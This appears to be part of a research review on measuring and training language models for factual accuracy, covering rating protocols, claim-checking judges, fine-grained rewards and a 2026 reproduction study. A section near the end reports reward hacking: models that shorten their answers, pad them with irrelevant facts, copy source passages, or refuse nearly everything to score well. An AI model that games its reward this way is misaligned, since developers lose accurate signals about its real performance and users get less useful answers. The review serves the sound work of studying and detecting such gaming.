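SAFE caught slightly more of the unsupported sentences, but it also rejected more than half of the supported ones. Its short search excerpts often can't confirm a technical claim. The scoring also counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any claim in it.

Two versions of DeepFact-Eval had been used to challenge the labels, and some of the resulting proposals became part of the final set. This gave DeepFact-Eval an advantage over SAFE, which was not used this way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a test set to the habits of the programs and auditors involved. They recommend a new expert review once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

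### The same summaries under four protocols

Researchers can also compare rating methods on the same answers without planting errors. This shows whether the methods give different results, but not which results are right about the facts.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared four ways of rating machine-written summaries. In the first, raters gave their general preferences, regardless of the article. In the second, they judged the summary against the article, and in the third, against a reference summary. In the fourth, the researchers split each reference summary into short facts, and crowdworkers marked which appeared in the machine's summary. The basic score is the share of these facts that appear, a form of recall.

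The results depended heavily on the protocol. Ratings based on the article had almost no correlation with ratings based on the reference summary, but they correlated strongly with raters' general preferences, which favoured longer summaries. Large language models such as GPT-3 did better than smaller, specially trained models when raters used the article, and worse when they used the reference summary.

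This is good evidence that a rater's general taste can dominate a rating meant to measure something specific. But the fact-based score measures only coverage, so the result isn't evidence about factual accuracy. A summary that includes every fact from the reference and adds a false date still scores 100%.

Crowdworkers agreed well on whether a fact appeared, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of summary ratings. The researchers wrote the lists of facts themselves, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on the harder step of deciding what counts as one fact. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the method because different people divide the same content into facts of different sizes, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Liu and colleagues had already argued that this shouldn't favour any system, because the same list applies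 to all of them.

They also calculated how many summaries such comparisons need. For two systems that differed by one or two points on an automatic measure of word overlap, 100 summaries gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference, and 500 gave about a 50% chance. Human evaluations at the time typically used 50 to 100 summaries.

The test with planted errors also needs many pairs when the gain is small. Suppose the preference and accuracy groups differ on 20% of pairs, and the accuracy rating is really better by five percentage points. The organiser would need about 620 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

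### Overall rankings and separate qualities

A more recent comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which runs ScholarQA-CS2, a test for systems that write research reports on computer science. A language model scores each report on whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether it covers the necessary points, whether its citations support its claims, and whether its claims have full support. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined how well these scores match human ratings. The two citation scores measure faithfulness, and none of the four scores measures factual accuracy.

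Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, ranked reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, two experts ranked the same three reports by overall preference, with ties allowed. They agreed on 55.0% of the 600 resulting pairwise comparisons.

That figure counts it as a disagreement when one expert reports a tie and the other has a preference. Hwang and colleagues report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. This can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit for the tie cases would produce 82.9% if the experts had opposite preferences in about 17% of comparisons.

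Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. It was 73.1% when they compared a strong system with a weak one, and 55.3% when they compared the two best. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because a higher figure may only mean that the answers were easier to tell apart.

The experts' overall rankings were a poor way to check the judge's scores for individual qualities. Hwang and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the four qualities directly, first on 20 existing questions close to their field and then on 25 questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The percentages show how often the judge's score for a quality favoured the same report as the experts, or also produced a tie:

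| Quality scored by the judge | Existing questions: experts' overall ranking | Existing questions: experts' rating of that quality | Own questions: experts' overall ranking | Own questions: experts' rating of that quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of necessary points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support a claim | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
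| Claims with full support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Separate ratings made a large difference for coverage but almost none for whether citations supported a claim. This may be partly because the experts and the judge each chose which claims to check. When 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed, they agreed with it on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

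Comparing three reports took an average of 90 minutes with the separate ratings, and 45 to 50 minutes with the overall ranking alone. The experts in the longer task rated the qualities before giving their overall ranking, which may have made the ratings and the ranking more similar.

The judge agreed with experts' overall rankings less often on the experts' own questions (57.3% of comparisons) than on the existing questions (65.0%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. But the figures come from only 75 and 60 comparisons, respectively, with different questions and slightly different systems, so the gap could be chance.

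A follow-up covered 151 cases where experts and the judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The experts saw the judge's verdict, and its reasoning where available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own in only 15% to 17% of cases. They switched more often on questions that were only close to their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions.

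No one knew the right answers to these disputes, so the experts who switched may have corrected their own mistakes or adopted the judge's. An organiser who shows raters a program's reasons should include some disputes with known answers, including some that the program gets wrong.

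## Using accuracy ratings in training and model choice

A developer who has collected accuracy ratings has to decide how much weight to give them relative to overall preference ratings. The developer can add the two scores, require a minimum accuracy before considering preference, or report them separately.

### Adding the scores or setting a minimum

Suppose a reward model trained on overall ratings gives the polished answer A about the Suez Canal 0.9 out of 1, and the plain answer B 0.5. Their factual precision is 0.8 and 1.0. With a weight *w* for accuracy, the weighted sum is

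$$\text{score} = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1-w) \times \text{preference}$$

At *w* = 0.5, A gets 0.85 and B gets 0.75, so training would favour the answer with the wrong year. B wins only if *w* is above two thirds. At *w* = 0.7, B leads by only 0.85 to 0.83, and A would win if raters liked B's plain style slightly less and gave it 0.4. As long as preference counts at all, a large enough advantage in style can outweigh an error.

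Setting a minimum precision prevents this trade. If an answer needs a precision of 0.95 before its preference score counts, answer A fails however much raters like it. Preference scores then decide only between answers that pass.

However, a minimum magnifies the checker's mistakes, because a single false alarm can cause a flawless answer to fail. A strict minimum can also leave a weak model with nothing to learn from, because all its attempts fail and get the same score. One solution is to adjust the minimum to the model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FactAlign that treats an answer as good if its score, a mix of precision and recall, is above the model's own average. Some answers always pass, but a weak model's passing answers may still be full of errors.

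When choosing between finished models, it is usually better to keep the accuracy and preference scores separate, because a combined score hides how the models differ on each. Suppose model X wins 60% of comparisons with a reference model and makes major errors in 12% of its answers, while model Y wins 50% and makes major errors in 5%. A company that writes product descriptions might reasonably pick X, but a pharmacy should pick Y.

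The pharmacy could also set a limit, such as major errors in at most 6% of answers, but it would need a large test to enforce that limit. A rate of 5% measured on 200 answers has a margin of error of three percentage points, so Y's true rate could be 8%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 1,800 answers.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

An overall rating gives the model one number for a whole answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave it separate rewards for separate errors. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Raters marked three groups of errors:

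- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that the passages contradict or don't mention
- missing information

For the first two groups, raters highlighted the faulty words. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but two raters agreed on whether there was a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether there was irrelevance or repetition for 83% of sentence parts. The researchers therefore turned the highlights into labels for whole sentences (facts) and for sentence parts separated by commas or semicolons (relevance). Raters judged missing information for the answer as a whole.

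A separate reward model learned to predict each group of errors. The first two give +1 for a piece of text without an error and −1 for one with an error, and the third gives a completeness score *c*. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total is

$$\text{reward} = 0.3\sum_{\text{parts}}(\pm 1) \;+\; 0.5\sum_{\text{sentences}}(\pm 1) \;+\; 0.3\,c$$

This is still a weighted sum, so correct sentences can offset false ones. An answer with three correct sentences and one false sentence gets a factual reward of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, the same as an answer with two correct sentences and no errors. But the model receives each reward at the end of the sentence it rates, so training can penalize the false sentence specifically.

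Marking errors took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as collecting preferences from the same raters. The raters marked and corrected only one answer per question, though, while they compared four for preferences. They checked facts only against the supplied passages, so their marks measure faithfulness to those passages. Having them search for evidence would have cost far more.

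The researchers compared training on the marks with training on preferences. The table shows their reward models' verdicts on 948 test questions:

| Training | Sentences without factual errors | Sentence parts without relevance errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| Examples, then preferences | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| Examples, then separate rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

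These verdicts are biased towards the last row, because the same reward models trained that version. But human raters who checked answers to 200 questions also found fewer factual errors in it than in the version trained on preferences. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other version in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate rewards therefore improved accuracy without an apparent loss in overall preference, at least for this small model.

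Training on preferences also reduced factual errors. These raters were given the relevant passages and told to consider every error they could find, which is more than raters are given for most overall ratings.

The factual reward model classified about 78% of sentences correctly. That is a modest result, because about two thirds of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, and on similar data a model could match that share by labeling every sentence error-free. The preference reward model did worse at its task, predicting only 57% of choices between two answers, where guessing would get 50%.

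The weight given to each rating mattered as much as the ratings themselves. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight of relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the weight of factual accuracy at 0.5, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. The model had shortened its answers by taking less from the passages, and made more mistakes as a result. A developer who changes one weight has to measure all the qualities again.

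### Training on checked claims

Human ratings are too slow for most training, so later methods use a program to split answers into claims and check them. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and scored them with FActScore. They paired the answers, labeled the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without using a separate reward model.

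For biographies by the small version of Llama 2, precision rose to 90%, from 70% for the same model trained only on example answers. Correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 per biography and incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the model hadn't simply written less. On medical questions, precision rose from 64% to 78%. A second version, which scored claims using the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia, reached 85% on biographies but made slightly fewer correct claims than the model trained only on example answers.

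The researchers didn't measure overall preference, but they noticed a change in style. GPT-4 judged 78% of sampled Llama 1 answers and 66% of sampled Llama 2 answers less conversational than before. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order, which scoring each claim separately can't detect.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried to protect preference by using accuracy only for requests that ask for facts. Their method ranks answers to those requests by precision and other answers by how well they follow the instructions. On biographies, they reported precision of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after ordinary DPO. A language model judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from ordinary DPO 51.2% of the time, so by these figures the gain in accuracy did not reduce preference.

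When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method, they also found a gain in accuracy, but a smaller one (54.2% against 51.6%). The judge now rated FLAME's answers better only 37.7% of the time. Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that Lin and colleagues hadn't released and use a newer judge, so the original claim may still be right for the original system. Both studies found that ordinary DPO lowered the precision of biographies by a little over two points, which supports the worry that training for general quality can make a model less accurate.

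Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored answers during training instead of preparing pairs beforehand. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, writes four answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. With *F* supported claims out of *T*, the reward for an answer in the right format is

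$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried several combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
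|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The models in the second and third rows look best on precision and detail alone, but the judge liked their answers less than the original model's because they contained true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the preference rate above 50%. A model trained with DPO on precision alone reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred it only 37.8% of the time.

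At μ = 0.1, an answer with nine correct claims and one wrong one scores higher than an answer with ten correct claims if the judge prefers the first answer's style. The wrong claim lowers the first term by 1/11, or about 0.09, while winning the judge's preference adds 0.1.

The study used no human raters. Chen and colleagues used different models as judges in training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect one model's biases. But they used the same general method of checking claims to compute the reward and to measure the results.

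### The 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reimplementation of five methods for training models to be more factual, and they could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9% and slightly reduced the number of supported claims. The published rise in precision was from 25.9% to 47.1%. But the reimplementation used only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so its result is weak evidence against the full method.

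FactAlign did better. Its released model has a precision of 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the model it started from, and makes slightly more supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general preference data that FactAlign normally mixes in, its combined score for precision and recall fell by 2.6 points. The original FactAlign paper also reports a small loss without this data. Accuracy training may therefore work better with ordinary preference data than without it.

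They also used all five methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. None improved it substantially. The choice of evidence had a larger effect than any of the training. When a program checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. A developer who sees a three-point gain should check whether it holds with different evidence before believing it.

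### How a model exploits an accuracy reward

The easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that answers from one model shrank sharply within a few training steps when the reward required every sentence to have support. One fix is to add a term for detail to the reward, as Chen and colleagues do. Another is to reward coverage of a list of points the answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* weights support for the claims at 0.5, coverage at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an answer that earns nothing for support can still get 0.5 by covering every point and staying relevant. Rewarding coverage prevents empty answers, but it also lets an answer make up for errors by covering more points.

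A reward for detail encourages padding. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A relevance judge can penalise such answers if its term in the reward is large enough. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward in their version of this method still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the precision term outweighed the judge's term.

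About 36% of that model's biographies contained such claims. This doesn't prove that training taught the model to pad, since the figure was at least as high for the other methods that produced long answers. The relevance filter was also correct for only 55% of the claims it removed, so the true share is probably lower.

Obvious facts are harder to penalise than irrelevant ones because they are on topic, so developers need a filter such as Core to remove them before scoring. Training on an automatic checker's verdicts can also push a model towards well-known facts, because it loses points for true facts that are hard to find online. In Amatya and colleagues' human audit, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

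Copying is a related problem when the model answers from supplied texts, because those texts nearly always support a copied sentence. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, their model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became about three quarters longer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copying as a way of gaming the reward and proposes a training method that never reinforces copied or empty sentences. Some developers penalize length instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a preference reward that keeps answers readable. But a length penalty has to be mild, or it brings back the short answers that a detail term is meant to prevent.

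A model can also refuse to answer. In KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, a correct answer to a short question earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If a correct answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b* and a refusal earns *c*, the model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above

$$p = \frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

Under KnowRL's scoring, answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds. If refusals earned no points, this threshold would be one third. A developer can choose the threshold to suit the subject. For drug doses, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal would make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 90%.

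Refusals can distort an accuracy score. On 500 short factual questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure leaves out refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Refusing may well be the right behaviour for a model that knows so little, but it isn't a gain in knowledge. In some of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything. This didn't happen in one run with a lower learning rate and an initial stage of example answers, so the reward alone doesn't determine how cautious a model becomes.

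Most of these methods also penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. This slows gaming but doesn't reliably prevent it, according to research cited in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, so developers still need the claim counts and refusal rates that Min and colleagues recommended. Amatya and colleagues add that scores should account for relevance.

### Where to spend a limited number of ratings

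The usual objection to accuracy ratings is their cost, and in training they cost too much for people to supply the reward directly. Chen and colleagues' method scores about 16,000 answers in one run. Human raters would cost about $64,000 for that many answers at FActScore's price of about $4 each, and about $1.4 million at the $85 each that Niwa and colleagues' more careful procedure costs.

Accuracy ratings can supply the labels that a reward model learns from. Wu and colleagues paid roughly $5,500 for marks on about 3,350 answers, then used the resulting reward models throughout training. Human raters can also check the program that gives the reward, which takes far fewer ratings than having them replace it.

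Some requests, such as a request for a poem, need no accuracy rating. FLAME uses a program to pick out the factual requests. This sorting may be less reliable than it sounds. Chen and colleagues tried it on real conversations and got so many poor results that they switched to invented questions. A developer should check a sample of the requests that the program labels as non-factual.

Accuracy ratings are most useful where they could change a decision or prevent serious harm. For example, if a developer plans to train on answers about drug doses, it would be hard to justify leaving any of them without an accuracy rating.

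Close preference votes are also worth checking for accuracy, because a factual error in one answer settles the choice when raters split evenly. But checking only close votes would miss the errors that matter most here, since a confident, polished answer with a wrong date may win by a wide margin. If answers must meet a minimum for accuracy, it makes more sense to check the winner of each vote first, and the other answer only if the winner fails. If 80% of winners pass, this takes an average of 1.2 checks per pair instead of 2.

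Random audits cover what the other choices leave out. Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers and can afford to check 1,000:

| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes topics | 500 | 500 | 60 (12%) |
| Close votes | 1,500 | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 250 | 20 (8%) |

Of the checked answers, 13% are wrong, but this overstates the overall rate because the developer deliberately checked more of the risky ones. Weighting each group by its size gives

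$$0.05 \times 12\% + 0.15 \times 20\% + 0.80 \times 8\% = 10\%$$

About 640 of the estimated 1,000 wrong answers are in the group with the lowest error rate, and the developer would not know about them without the random audit.

The audits have to continue during training, because a model that learns to exploit the checker will score higher without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues had people count the errors in answers from before and after training. For biographies, precision rose by 26 points according to the raters and 25 according to FActScore. For medical questions, it rose by 18 points according to the raters and 27 according to FActScore, so about a third of the medical improvement measured by FActScore did not appear in the human ratings.
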